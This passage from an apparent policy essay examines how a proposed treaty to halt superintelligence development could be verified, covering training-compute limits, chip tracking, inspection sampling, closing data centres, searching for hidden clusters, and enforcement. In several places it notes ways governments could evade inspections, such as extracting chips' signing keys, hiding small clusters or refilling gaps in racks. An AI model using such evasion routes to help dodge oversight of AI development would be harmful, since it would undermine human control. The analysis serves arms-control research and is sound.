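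The incident mechanism was still not working in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.) The ten signatories of that accord promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. Their cooperation could one day help inspectors trace chips, but the accord does not restrict what the signatories own.

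Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Neither side has explained how this will work in practice (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The same week, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in other countries.

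### A draft agreement and its thresholds

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation, argues that building superintelligence with present methods would probably kill everyone, and has published a proposal with a complete treaty text. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards AI much smarter than humans. They admit that the political will does not exist and describe their numbers as guesses.

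The draft limits training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, which engineers call FLOP, for floating-point operations:

- nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 operations;
- nobody may train an existing model further with more than 10^23;
- anyone who plans a training run above 10^22 must report it, get approval and let inspectors monitor it.

The first limit is low. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 operations, and by mid-2025 developers had trained 50 to 100 models above the limit. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they chose a limit they think is well below the dangerous level.

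Article V of the draft would require any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared centre. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24, so a smaller cluster could do little forbidden training in a reasonable time.

Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters, gather them into declared centres and submit a register, called the baseline declaration. It would list the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. Governments would update it every 90 days. A large data centre could stay where it was, under the same owner, but the owner of a small cluster would have to move it to a bigger building and use it remotely, as many firms already do with rented chips.

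An owner who wanted to move chips would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. Broken and surplus chips would count as working ones until inspectors certified their destruction, and nobody could destroy chips without supervision or resell the parts without permission. Iraq destroyed its missile engines in secret, and UN inspectors spent years trying to verify it, which shows why these rules are useful.

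Article VII covers how the chips are used. Inspectors would be on site continuously, with cameras and with meters for power, heat and network traffic. Operators would declare the work their chips had done, and inspectors would have some of it rerun to check whether the results matched. They could also limit the speed of the connections between chips, because training needs much faster connections than running a finished model. If these checks could not give enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would keep confirming that they stayed off.

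Military and intelligence data centres could allow foreigners less physical access and rely more on automatic monitoring. Governments would probably not sign without this concession, but these centres would also be the most convenient places for a government to cheat. A version of the draft on the website of the book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies assigns the inspections to a single international agency, while the 2025 paper leaves more of the checking to the United States and China.

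### Monitoring chips or destroying them

Scher and colleagues considered destroying the world's AI chips but decided against it. They estimate that without existing chips and chip factories, a country might need a decade or more to build the capacity to develop superintelligence. With the chips in place, it could move much faster. But they think inspectors can monitor the chips, and that people should keep benefiting from the models they already have.

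The Allies made a similar bargain in Germany in the 1920s when they let firms convert their plants, and the six powers made one with Iran in 2015 when they let it store its centrifuges. The bargain with AI chips is riskier because chips work so fast. By the paper's figures, a centre with 100,000 H100s would pass 10^24 operations in under three hours. The IAEA's shortest estimate for turning nuclear material into bomb parts is seven days.

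A model just above the limit would not be a weapon, though, since companies sold dozens of such models in 2025. Suppose a dangerous model needs a hundred times as much training (an invented figure, because nobody knows the real one). The same centre would then need about 12 days to train it, and governments would have to detect the training, decide how to respond and stop it within that time. None of the governments in the earlier cases decided that quickly about a violation in somebody else's factory, so a centre of this size would be safe only if inspectors could switch it off without asking their governments first.

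### What inspectors could verify now

Some of the methods in Article VII already exist, but many don't. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. They say most of the other approaches they examined need years of research first. MIRI's 2026 *Summary* of their report still recommends starting that research early.

One such approach is a chip that reports its own location. It would answer signals from several servers around the world, and the delays would show roughly where it was. Because no signal can travel faster than light, a quick answer proves that whatever answered is nearby. The weak point is the secret key the chip uses to sign its answers. If the owner extracted the key, another machine could answer from somewhere else, and current chips are not secure enough to stop a well-equipped government from extracting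 it.

Inspectors could also use "compute accounting", which resembles the material balances used in Iraq and South Africa. An operator records every job, inspectors verify the records, and both sides add up the hours. If the chips could have run for a million hours in a month and the verified jobs account for 990,000, at most 10,000 hours could have gone to forbidden work. It is hard to verify the jobs without seeing trade secrets or military data. Scher and Thiergart suggest repeating some of the jobs on computers that both sides trust, but no such computers exist yet.

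*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle provide assurance on its own. It covers only the use of thousands of chips for several months.

| Layer | How it works | Readiness, according to the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip records traces of what it has done | Unsolved technical problems; insecure chips may need replacing |
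| Network taps | Devices that both sides have checked read the data passing between chips | Some versions would fit existing chips; the strongest need new hardware |
| Power meters and similar sensors | Measured use has to match the declared work | Unsolved technical problems; also needs trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Ready; effectiveness unclear |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies between accounts | Ready; depends on how well people lie |
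| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages, hacking | In use; effectiveness unclear, and other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues think that until engineers have made substantial progress, a government could probably evade the three technical layers. They are more hopeful about the long run because they could outline a plausible solution to every problem they found. The other three layers are ready now, and inspectors and intelligence services used them in Germany, Iraq and the Soviet Union with mixed results.

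The greatest doubts are about meters inside the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that the ones a treaty needs most are the least mature. An H100 already has counters that record how many operations it performs, but Nvidia built them to find faults, and the owner can access them through the chip's software. Engineers have proposed stronger designs but have not built a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such meters, and another four years to get them into enough chips.

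Software that recognises AI training from the outside has been correct 95 per cent of the time in tests, but Ansari notes that the operators in those tests were not trying to deceive anyone. Nobody has published how often power readings would raise a false alarm, for example by making a climate simulation look like AI.

Most of this unfinished technology is for monitoring chips that are running. Inspectors who only have to confirm that a data centre is off, empty or scrapped can manage with seals, ordinary electricity meters and a list of serial numbers. With today's technology, it is therefore easier to verify that a data centre has been closed than to monitor one that is still running, although most governments would rather accept monitoring.

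### Closing a data centre step by step

Article V covers several parts of a closure, and the earlier nuclear and chemical cases suggest how to carry out the rest. Suppose a government agrees to close a data centre with 100,000 servers of eight chips each. With 800,000 chips in all, it would be one of the largest in the world.

The government first declares the site, listing the building, rack and serial number of every server and chip. It also lists spares, broken parts and deliveries on the way.

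Inspectors then compare the list with the sales records of chip makers, server builders and distributors. The comparison is another balance:

chips delivered = chips in declared centres + small clusters + chips in storage or transit + chips exported or destroyed + chips unaccounted for

Public figures are far too rough for this. In most of Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales, the high end of the range is about twice the low end. The estimates include delivered chips that nobody has installed yet and don't account for chips that owners have retired. The makers' own records would be much better, but they name only the first buyer, and chips change hands. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

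Next, inspectors confirm the location. For a centre this big, they can compare the site with satellite images taken before the agreement, then visit it. Location matters more for chips than for steelworks, because a lorry can carry away hundreds of servers overnight. Personnel should therefore guard the exits from the first day, as the draft proposes for the largest centres. If there is any gap in the guard, inspectors have to start the count again.

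Inspectors then do a physical count. They pick entries from the list and look for those machines in the racks, to find any that are missing. They also pick machines from the racks and look for them on the list, to find any that nobody declared. Finally, they run a test calculation on some of the chips, since a case with the right serial number may contain a broken chip or no chip.

Cutting the power is the first step that changes what the owner can do. Technicians shut down the servers and disconnect the supply, and inspectors seal the switches and install their own meters and cameras. A closed centre is much easier to check than a working one because it should use so little power. Eight hundred thousand H100s and their cooling would draw over a thousand megawatts, while a closed building needs only enough for a few lamps and cameras. Even a thousand chips running secretly would draw over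 a megawatt, which would show clearly on a meter.

When servers are removed from a building, inspectors scan each one as it leaves the rack, seal the containers, travel with them and scan the servers again on arrival. Storing the servers in another country would be safer than storing them on site, as Libya and North Korea showed, but the host country would then hold a large stock of someone else's chips and would need monitoring too.

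Destruction is the last step. The draft leaves the method to a later annex, but shredding would be an obvious choice, because nobody can reassemble a chip from fragments. Inspectors scan each server again at the shredder and retest a few at random just before shredding. They film the work, weigh the scrap, and issue a certificate that lists the serial numbers.

The certificate proves that the destroyed chips were the declared ones only if each serial number appears in the maker's records, on the declaration, and in the records kept at the rack, for the container and at the shredder. If one container's records have a one-night gap, the inspectors can still prove that they destroyed its contents, but not that these were the chips they had tested. Retesting at the shredder removes some of that risk.

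The steps differ greatly in how easily the owner can reverse them. The times below are estimates by analogy with the nuclear cases, since nobody has tried any of them with a data centre.

| Step | What the owner still has | Likely time to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration, matching, location and count | Everything | Nothing to reverse, though the owner cannot take the information back |
| Power-off under seal | All the chips, in their racks | Hours to days |
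| Removal to a store in the same country | All the chips, and an empty building with power and cooling | Weeks to months |
| Removal abroad | The empty building | Until the host returns the chips or the owner gets others |
| Destruction | The empty building | Until the owner gets new chips |

How long the effects in the last two rows would last depends on who can still make chips. In every row, the owner keeps its engineers and trained models. A model is a computer file, so, like a weapon drawing, it can survive in a copy that no inspector knows about. Developers have also already published many models for anyone to download.

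Storing AI chips has an advantage over storing uranium, because chips usually become outdated within a few years. A store of 2026 chips might be worth little by 2032, but only if somebody keeps making better ones. If the same agreement also stopped the production of new chips, the stored ones would remain the best in the world, and their owner would have a strong reason to want them back.

### What 300 random checks can show

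Inspectors who leave a centre in place cannot look at all 100,000 servers on every visit, but they can learn a lot from a sample. Suppose that 1,000 of the declared servers, one per cent, are missing. An inspector who picks one entry from the list at random has a 99 per cent chance of finding the machine where it should be. The chance of finding all the machines on 300 such checks, and so missing the whole gap, is:

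0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

The inspectors therefore have a 95 per cent chance of noticing that something is wrong. If each check takes ten minutes, ten inspectors can do all 300 in five hours. They must choose the entries themselves, and the operator must not find out which ones they chose in time to fill the gaps from other racks.

The 1,000 servers in that one per cent contain 8,000 chips, which could perform 10^24 operations in about a day and a half if they were H100s. Inspectors need many more checks to find smaller gaps with the same confidence. The number of checks needed is roughly three divided by the missing fraction, until the sample becomes a large part of the whole.

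| Missing servers | Chips in them | Time for those chips to reach 10^24 operations | Checks needed for a 95% chance of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8,000 | 1.5 days | 300 |
| 100 | 800 | 15 days | 3,000 |
| 10 | 80 | 5 months | 26,000 |
| 3 | 24 | 16 months | 63,000 |

The last row shows the smallest gap that the draft agreement forbids, because the agreement allows anyone to keep 16 chips, which is exactly two servers' worth. To be reasonably sure of finding that gap, inspectors would have to check nearly two-thirds of the building. That would take the same ten people about 130 working days, so a sampling plan has to accept some missing chips. When a centre is being emptied, however, somebody handles every server anyway, so inspectors can scan them all.

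Sampling also cannot detect undeclared servers, however many checks inspectors make, because they draw the sample from the declaration. Suppose a government declares 100,000 servers and keeps another 20,000 in a building it left off the list. If all the declared servers are in place, the government will pass whether inspectors check 300 of them or all 100,000.

In the IAEA's terms, the 300 checks test whether the declaration is correct, but not whether it is complete. Likewise, the Allied engineers in Germany did not find undeclared arms works by recounting lathes in the listed factories.

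### Searching for undeclared data centres

Large data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI finds them through company announcements, news reports, building permits and satellite images, and often estimates their size from the cooling equipment outside. It does this without secret sources or any right to enter the sites.

Its results also show the limits of public information. The sites it tracks had about 5.2 million H100-equivalents in March 2026, only 26 per cent of the world total, according to a copy of its note *Largest AI Data Center*. The organisation concentrates on sites that opened in 2024 or later and will use about 100 megawatts or more, enough for roughly 90,000 H100s. It thinks it has missed few of the biggest sites, but smaller ones are harder to find and together use a great deal of power.

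Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s. These need large buildings and their own electrical substations, and their waste heat appears on infrared images. Inspectors could also visit every site with unusually high power use, such as an aluminium smelter, to confirm its stated use. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether centres with 1,000 chips can be found, and they expect great difficulty with clusters of fewer than 100.

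| Size of cluster, in H100s | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Deadline for finding and registering it | Use of satellite and aerial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 3 hours | Day 1 | Very useful |
| 10,000 | about a day | Day 1 | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Some use |
| 100 | 4 months | Day 100 | None |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | None |

The 1,000-chip row is the most worrying. A cluster of that size could break the draft's main limit in under two weeks, and inspectors could not count on seeing it from above. Several hidden clusters could also share one training run, though engineers still find this slower and harder than training in one place.

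The rows of the table are also likely to change. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. If that continued for three years, a cluster of 1,000 chips could do what takes 27,000 today, and inspectors would have to look for much smaller sites to provide the same protection. The draft would therefore ban much of the research that leads to such improvements, but this would be harder to verify than anything to do with chips, because researchers can do some of the work with pencil and paper.

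For clusters that can't be seen from the air, the draft relies on supply records and people. Records are useful for clusters of every size, because even a secret government project probably got its chips from one of a few makers, and inspectors could trace a sample of sales from the factory to the rack. Records are less useful for chips that smugglers have already moved. Even the low end of the paper's estimate for China, 100,000 H100s, would fill a hundred clusters of 1,000.

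People are the remaining source of information. Building a data centre takes electricians, cooling engineers, drivers and suppliers as well as AI researchers, and any of them might reveal a secret one. If 200 people know about it and each has a one per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87 per cent. This assumes they decide independently, but a government would choose people it trusted and frighten the rest. Baker and colleagues say that the value of whistleblowers depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons network ran for about 15 years before a senior insider defected.

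## Preventing decommissioned computing capacity from being rebuilt

A government that has let inspectors shred its AI chips still has its engineers, its trained models and empty buildings with a good power supply. It could make or buy new chips, use chips in another country, or find ways to do more with the few it kept. Germany, Iraq and Iran tried similar things with weapons.

### Making new chips

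An AI chip starts as a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. Lithography machines project the circuit pattern onto the wafer with light, and other machines in the same factory etch and coat it between exposures. A different factory makes high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply the processor with data fast enough to keep it busy. A packaging plant then joins the processor to the memory.

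Very few companies can do the hardest steps in making advanced AI chips. In 2025, according to Scher and colleagues, the Dutch firm ASML was the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns. TSMC of Taiwan made about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and two or three firms dominated high-bandwidth memory. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) offered what he called a speculative guess that about three factories made the processors for all the world's AI chips.

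UN inspectors in Iraq also focused on bottlenecks, using cameras to monitor the stages that any missile had to pass through. Libya never rebuilt its nuclear programme after it lost its foreign suppliers.

The comparison holds well for a country that would have to import its lithography machines. It is much weaker for China, where companies already make some notable AI chips, and Scher and colleagues mention this as a reason not to overstate their case. They estimate that a country without chips or fabs might need a decade or more to rebuild, but this assumes that nobody sells it the machines. West Germany replaced the machine tools it lost after 1945 within a few years because many firms made them. If several more companies learned to build advanced lithography machines, chipmaking equipment would become just as easy to replace.

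### Article VI and the case for tighter rules on equipment

Under Article VI of the draft agreement, inspectors would follow new chips from the fab and the memory factory through testing, packaging and assembly to installation in a declared data centre. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

Checking several stages is important because chips are so small. The American inspectors at Votkinsk only had to look for missiles that filled a railcar. A standard wafer has room for about 60 processors the size of the one in an H100, and a carrier that one person can lift holds 25 wafers, so a missing carrier could contain up to 1,500 processors. Whoever took it would still need high-bandwidth memory and a packaging plant, and inspectors would be watching those too. Inspectors should have little trouble distinguishing AI chips from ordinary phone chips made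 in the same fabs, since AI chips have far more memory and specialised circuits.

The rules on sales depend on the product and the buyer.

| Product | Sale to a member of the agreement | Sale to anyone else |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Normally approved, and tracked | Normally refused |
| Equipment for making AI chips | Only if the Executive Council agrees unanimously | Normally refused |
| Other advanced chips, and equipment for making them | Unrestricted | Only with authorisation |

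The Executive Council would at first consist of the United States and China, so either could stop a sale of equipment. Scher and colleagues want stricter rules for equipment than for AI chips because chips are useful for only a few years, while a fab can make new ones for many years. They worry most about a country that joins the agreement, builds a chip industry and then withdraws.

Iran's centrifuges support the distinction. Once inspectors lost track of the workshops, they could learn little about how many more centrifuges Iran had by counting the installed ones. However, strict rules give a state that cannot buy lithography machines more reason to develop its own. The draft would ban research into better ways of making AI chips, but a state willing to build a secret fab would presumably ignore the ban.

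The Executive Council could also cap the number of AI chips that factories make each year, leaving enough to replace old ones and allow modest growth. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, likewise combine production caps with export controls in their plan for a "Compute Pause Button". Planners who tried to limit German machine tools in 1946 discovered that a cap on output is weak because output depends on how heavily a factory uses its machines. A fab that ran at half capacity under a cap could double its output as soon as its government left the agreement. To prevent this, the Council would have to limit the machines as well as the chips.

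Paragraph 3 of Article VI ends the monitoring of a fab once its owner has closed it or switched it to other products under supervision, which looks like a mistake. The Allies stopped visiting converted German arms works in 1927 and had no right to return. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors ten years of access to a converted plant. Inspectors need access for at least that long to a fab that has switched from AI chips to phone chips, because it keeps the same lithography machines. Article VI also covers potential producers of AI chips, so inspectors might be able to keep monitoring the fab under that category, but it would be better for the text to say so.

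Inspecting Taiwan's fabs would be diplomatically difficult because most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty either, but it admits IAEA nuclear inspectors under a three-way arrangement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for its fabs.

If all this monitoring proved impossible, governments could ban new AI chips altogether. Inspectors would still have to visit fabs to check that they weren't making AI chips, and people doing permitted work would lose the benefits of new ones.

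### Chips in other countries

Germany evaded the Treaty of Versailles partly through private firms abroad, which its officials said the treaty did not cover. The draft agreement would close that loophole for its members by forbidding them to fund, host, supervise or supply banned research anywhere. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that employs someone in a second to operate chips in a third. All three governments would be responsible for stopping the research.

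The rules do not bind a country that hasn't joined, just as the Treaty of Versailles did not bind the Soviet Union. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States and China stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next country would catch up with them in perhaps a couple of years. They expect nearly all states to join under pressure from these two. That is plausible for most countries, but less so for one already under heavy sanctions, with little more to lose.

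The German comparison understates the danger of foreign capacity in one respect. The German army would have had to bring shells home from Russian factories across a hostile Poland or by sea. A company can use a foreign data centre from its own offices from the first day and send home the model it trains there over a cable. The draft would let outsiders rent chips in member countries because inspectors would be monitoring those chips anyway, though it also allows for a ban.

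Most of the German factories in Russia failed in the poor Soviet economy. A hidden data centre could also be hard to sustain in a country without its own chip industry, because it would depend on smuggled chips and spare parts, and each purchase would give investigators another chance to find it. But smugglers have probably already moved very large numbers of chips into China, and most of those chips need no further deliveries to keep working. Finding a hidden data centre may not lead to action either, since the Allies did nothing about the German factories when they learned of them.

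### Engineers, papers and trained models

Destroying equipment does not erase people's knowledge, as Germany's tank designers showed. But in chipmaking, knowledge is less of a threat without equipment, because engineers need working machines to keep up their skills and learn new processes. Engineers who lose their jobs will also look for other work, as Iraq's nuclear scientists did.

AI developers have published many of their methods, so inspectors cannot collect the papers and code, and anyone with a few chips can practise the methods. Article VIII of the draft would therefore restrict new research that makes general-purpose models more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips and on ways to train models outside monitored sites. It would allow research on specific uses such as medical diagnosis.

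To enforce the restrictions, inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions more know the basics. Tracking the companies' staff seems feasible, but tracking everyone else would be a huge and unpleasant task, and Scher admits that verifying the research ban is a weak point of the plan.

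There are precedents for restricting research. An American law of 1946 made information about atomic weapons secret from the moment it was created, even by private researchers. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed not to do certain experiments with recombinant DNA. Neither case is very close to that of AI. Atomic weapons research had mostly begun in secret government laboratories, whereas much of AI research began in public, and the biologists were giving up a few experiments rather than their careers. A better precedent may be the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, which kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs, though AI researchers would expect more money than those scientists did.

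Arms inspectors never had to deal with anything like a trained model, which can write code and help with research itself, whereas an old tank drawing needs an engineer to interpret it. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that existing models could do much to advance the development of superintelligence. Developers have since released more capable models, and the draft would let their owners keep running them. If such a model can do useful AI research, inspectors have to check what people use it for, which Scher and colleagues expect to be much harder than checking that nobody is training a new one.

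### Better algorithms

Suppose an agreement destroys 99 per cent of the chips that a country uses to train its most advanced models. Its researchers then improve their methods so that, each year, they can do *g* times as much with the same computing capacity. After *t* years, the remaining one per cent of the chips is worth 0.01 × *g*^*t* of the original capacity. It matches today's most advanced training when:

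0.01 × *g*^*t* = 1, or *t* = ln 100 / ln *g*

If *g* is three, this takes about 4.2 years. The table gives the time for other rates and remnant sizes.

| Share of chips kept | *g* = 3 | *g* = 6 | *g* = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 0.8 years |
| 1% | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.7 years |
| 0.1% | 6.3 years | 3.9 years | 2.5 years |

The rate of three comes from a 2024 study by Ho and others, which Scher and colleagues cite as the historical trend. The rates of six and 16 are assumptions, included to show how much the result depends on the rate. Each further tenfold cut in the number of chips adds the same amount of time, about two years at the historical rate and ten months at the fastest. Destroying the last few chips therefore gains no more time than destroying the first 90 per cent, and it is much harder because inspectors have to find them.

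Several things could make the real time shorter. If the owner let a training run take a year instead of three months, the remaining chips would need to become only 25 times as productive instead of 100, which would take 2.9 years at the historical rate. Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and others credit the transformer, a 2017 design on which most current language models rest, with cutting the necessary computing by a factor of 7.2. Another jump of that size on top of the usual trend would reduce the 4.2 years to 2.4. Researchers have also found ways to get better answers from a finished model by letting it compute for longer, which requires no new training.

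The time would probably be longer, mainly because researchers test new methods by running experiments on chips. With one per cent of the chips they could test far fewer ideas, and a research ban would slow them further even if some people broke it. The historical rate comes from a period when companies were buying chips as fast as they could, so it is probably too high, by an unknown amount, for a country that has just destroyed most of its chips.

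The German navy did something similar when it welded the hull of its pocket battleship to save weight under the treaty's tonnage limit. The comparison holds in principle, since both limits apply to an input when the real concern is what the owner can do with it. But welding saves weight only once, whereas AI methods have been improving every year.

Al Ramiah and colleagues would deal with this by having experts lower the limits regularly. The experts would test models on a broad range of tasks and tighten the limits whenever a model reached a given score with less computing than before. This works for large training runs that inspectors already monitor, but it is less useful for the chips that people may keep unmonitored. Sixteen H100s now need two years to reach the draft's main training limit. If training keeps becoming more efficient at the historical rate, in three years they could train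 an equally capable model in about four weeks. The authorities would then have to track down previously legal clusters of 16 chips. Scher and colleagues warn that the search would eventually extend to ordinary home computers.

### Withdrawal

Under Article XV, any state could leave the agreement with 12 months' notice. During that year it would have to send its larger chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment out of the country to places the Executive Council approved, or make them permanently unusable. These terms are much stricter than those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires only 90 days' notice.

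A government in a hurry probably would not comply. Scher and colleagues point to North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and has endured sanctions ever since. A state that wanted its chips back could remove the seals and cameras within days, as North Korea did in 2002, and give notice afterwards.

Scher and colleagues mention some physical obstacles governments could add. One is to put key data centres in third countries, which could confiscate them if the owner left the agreement. The experience of Libya and North Korea supports this. Another is to make new chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences. The United States and China could also install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's data centres. The switches would make a violation much easier to stop, but each side would worry that the other might use its switch in a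 trade dispute, or that a hacker might find it.

### Article XII and its critics

Article XII covers attempts to build superintelligence, including by states that never joined. A party with credible evidence of such an attempt could take "Protective Actions", ranging from cyber sabotage and seizing chips to bombing a data centre. Unless time was short, it would first have to try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. It would have to state publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and it could not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. The other parties would promise not to retaliate. MIRI's May 2026 summary describes this as a right to narrow, targeted operations when other methods are ineffective.

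The aim is to shorten the decision stage of the timing condition. The draft would also give an accused state only 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. Even that is slow for chips, because by the figures used earlier, a centre with 100,000 H100s could finish a training run a hundred times over the limit in about 12 days. The explanation alone could take up more than two-fifths of that time.

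Agreeing on the rules in advance would not make governments willing to use them. Britain and France had a treaty right to ask for an investigation of Germany in 1933 and did not use it. Attacking a data centre in a nuclear-armed country would be a far more dangerous decision than asking for an investigation. The clause is a more credible threat against weak states than against strong ones, which have most of the chips.

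One objection to Article XII is that the UN Charter takes priority over it. Koplow (2016), in *Enforcing Nuclear Disarmament*, considers a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons that would let a new body with no vetoes authorise force against violators. He argues that states cannot bypass the Charter so easily, because Article 103 gives it priority over other treaties. The same problem applies to Article XII, which does not even require a vote before an attack. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the Charter, and argue that superintelligence would develop too fast for states to wait. But Article 51 refers to an armed attack, and training a model is not one in any ordinary sense.

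Another objection is that the clause sets a bad example. In an online discussion of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an earlier proposal to shut down AI development, one commenter agreed that an Israeli attack had been justified but thought a treaty approving such attacks in advance would be unprecedented and inflammatory. The commenter noted that states had sometimes used force to stop the spread of nuclear weapons but had never signed an agreement to bomb anyone they suspected of having a reactor. Scher and colleagues answer that states will act in self-defence whatever a treaty allows. They think an explicit clause deters violators better and lets the parties set conditions on the use of force.

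Someone has to judge whether those conditions are met, and the draft does not really provide for that. The Executive Council would review each attack, but it acts only by consensus, so it could apparently condemn an American or Chinese attack only if the attacker agreed.

The precedents that Scher and colleagues cite are also less encouraging than they suggest. These precedents include the air strikes on Iraq in 1998 and on Iran in 2025, both of which led to inspectors losing much of their access. A strike on a data centre could destroy many chips, but it would give the government a reason to expel the inspectors who might find the rest.

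### Who should inspect

Several researchers have used the history of arms control to work out what kind of inspectorate to set up. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, uses a database at the Alva Myrdal Centre in Uppsala that covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95 per cent of the time and used inspectors from an international organisation 5 per cent of the time. Treaties among many states used international inspectors 47 per cent of the time. International organisations also used cameras, seals and other remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other.

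From this they argue that a new AI organisation, rather than the IAEA, should continuously monitor power use, chip exports and cloud services, and carry out inspections when something looks wrong. The draft agreement sets up a technical body but lets the United States and China run their own inspections alongside it, because neither would trust anyone else's conclusions.

The Uppsala figures show what governments chose, which may not be what worked best. The Control Commission in Germany and UNSCOM in Iraq were both multinational, and divisions among the governments behind them were a major reason their work ended. Still, the figures fit the draft fairly well, since two rivals can inspect each other but a hundred countries can't all send teams to one another's data centres.

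Andersson Sundén and colleagues also want suspicious readings to trigger inspections automatically. They argue that governments do not request challenge inspections when a great power protects the suspect. This can't be the whole explanation, since no government has requested one against any country under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Automatic triggers would also help with other reasons governments hold back, because no government would have to make an accusation or reveal its sources, though false alarms are the obvious risk.

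The draft would require a host country to admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only after the Executive Council had agreed by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Council vote to stop it. The Convention's rule is clearly better for finding hidden chips, though the two governments might refuse to sign without a veto.

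In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) assesses which of 24 IAEA tools would work for AI, without taking a position on an "IAEA for AI". She rates a shared database of public information as highly feasible because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. Voluntary reports by AI companies are the next most feasible. She rates full hardware inventories as low in feasibility because no organisation has the power to demand them. An agreement to close data centres needs those inventories most, since they are its baseline declaration. The obstacle is political, though, and an agreement that created an organisation with that power would remove it.

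### Dual use, speed and staff

Andersson Sundén and colleagues think dual use is a harder problem for AI than for earlier treaties, because sarin has no civilian use, while the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. But sarin is an easy case. Inspectors in Germany, Iraq and Syria also had to deal with lathes, fermenters and chlorine, which all have civilian uses. The new problem with AI is that the most capable models are both the most useful and, Scher argues, the most dangerous, so governments cannot ban the most dangerous models and keep all the benefits.

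Scher also compares AI with the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, which governments agreed in 1987 to phase out. The market for those chemicals was worth about $10 billion, while investors valued Nvidia alone at $4 trillion in 2025. The first figure is sales and the second is a company's value, so the true difference is smaller, and Scher estimates it at very roughly thirtyfold. That is still enough to make owners press hard for exemptions, as German industry and its workers did in 1949.

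Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that the inspection rules for chemical weapons have hardly changed since 1997, whereas AI capabilities change every six to 24 months. In an emergency, the draft would let the head of its technical body immediately change the training limits, the size of permitted clusters and the list of restricted research. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. This is much faster than amending a treaty, but a month may be too short for two rival governments to agree on technical changes.

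Staffing is a more practical worry. Inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior engineers at AI companies earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also makes its inspectors leave after seven years, so it loses experience, though less than UNSCOM did by borrowing experts for a few months at a time.

Money could solve much of this. A hundred engineers at a million dollars each would cost $100 million a year, while the chips for a single data centre with 800,000 H100s would cost about $25 billion at 2025 prices. Most of the people needed to watch a closed data centre would read meters, check seals and scan serial numbers, so they would not have to be AI engineers. The expensive specialists would work mainly on data centres still in operation and on suspicious research.

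### How much certainty is enough

Baker's study of nuclear verification is the most optimistic of these comparisons. He concludes that, with enough preparation, checking large-scale AI training through its chips would involve no foreseeable difficulties worse than those nuclear inspectors overcame. For example, nearly all states have disclosed where their civilian nuclear plants are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. Engineers would still have to develop inspection methods that are secure and affordable and that protect trade secrets.

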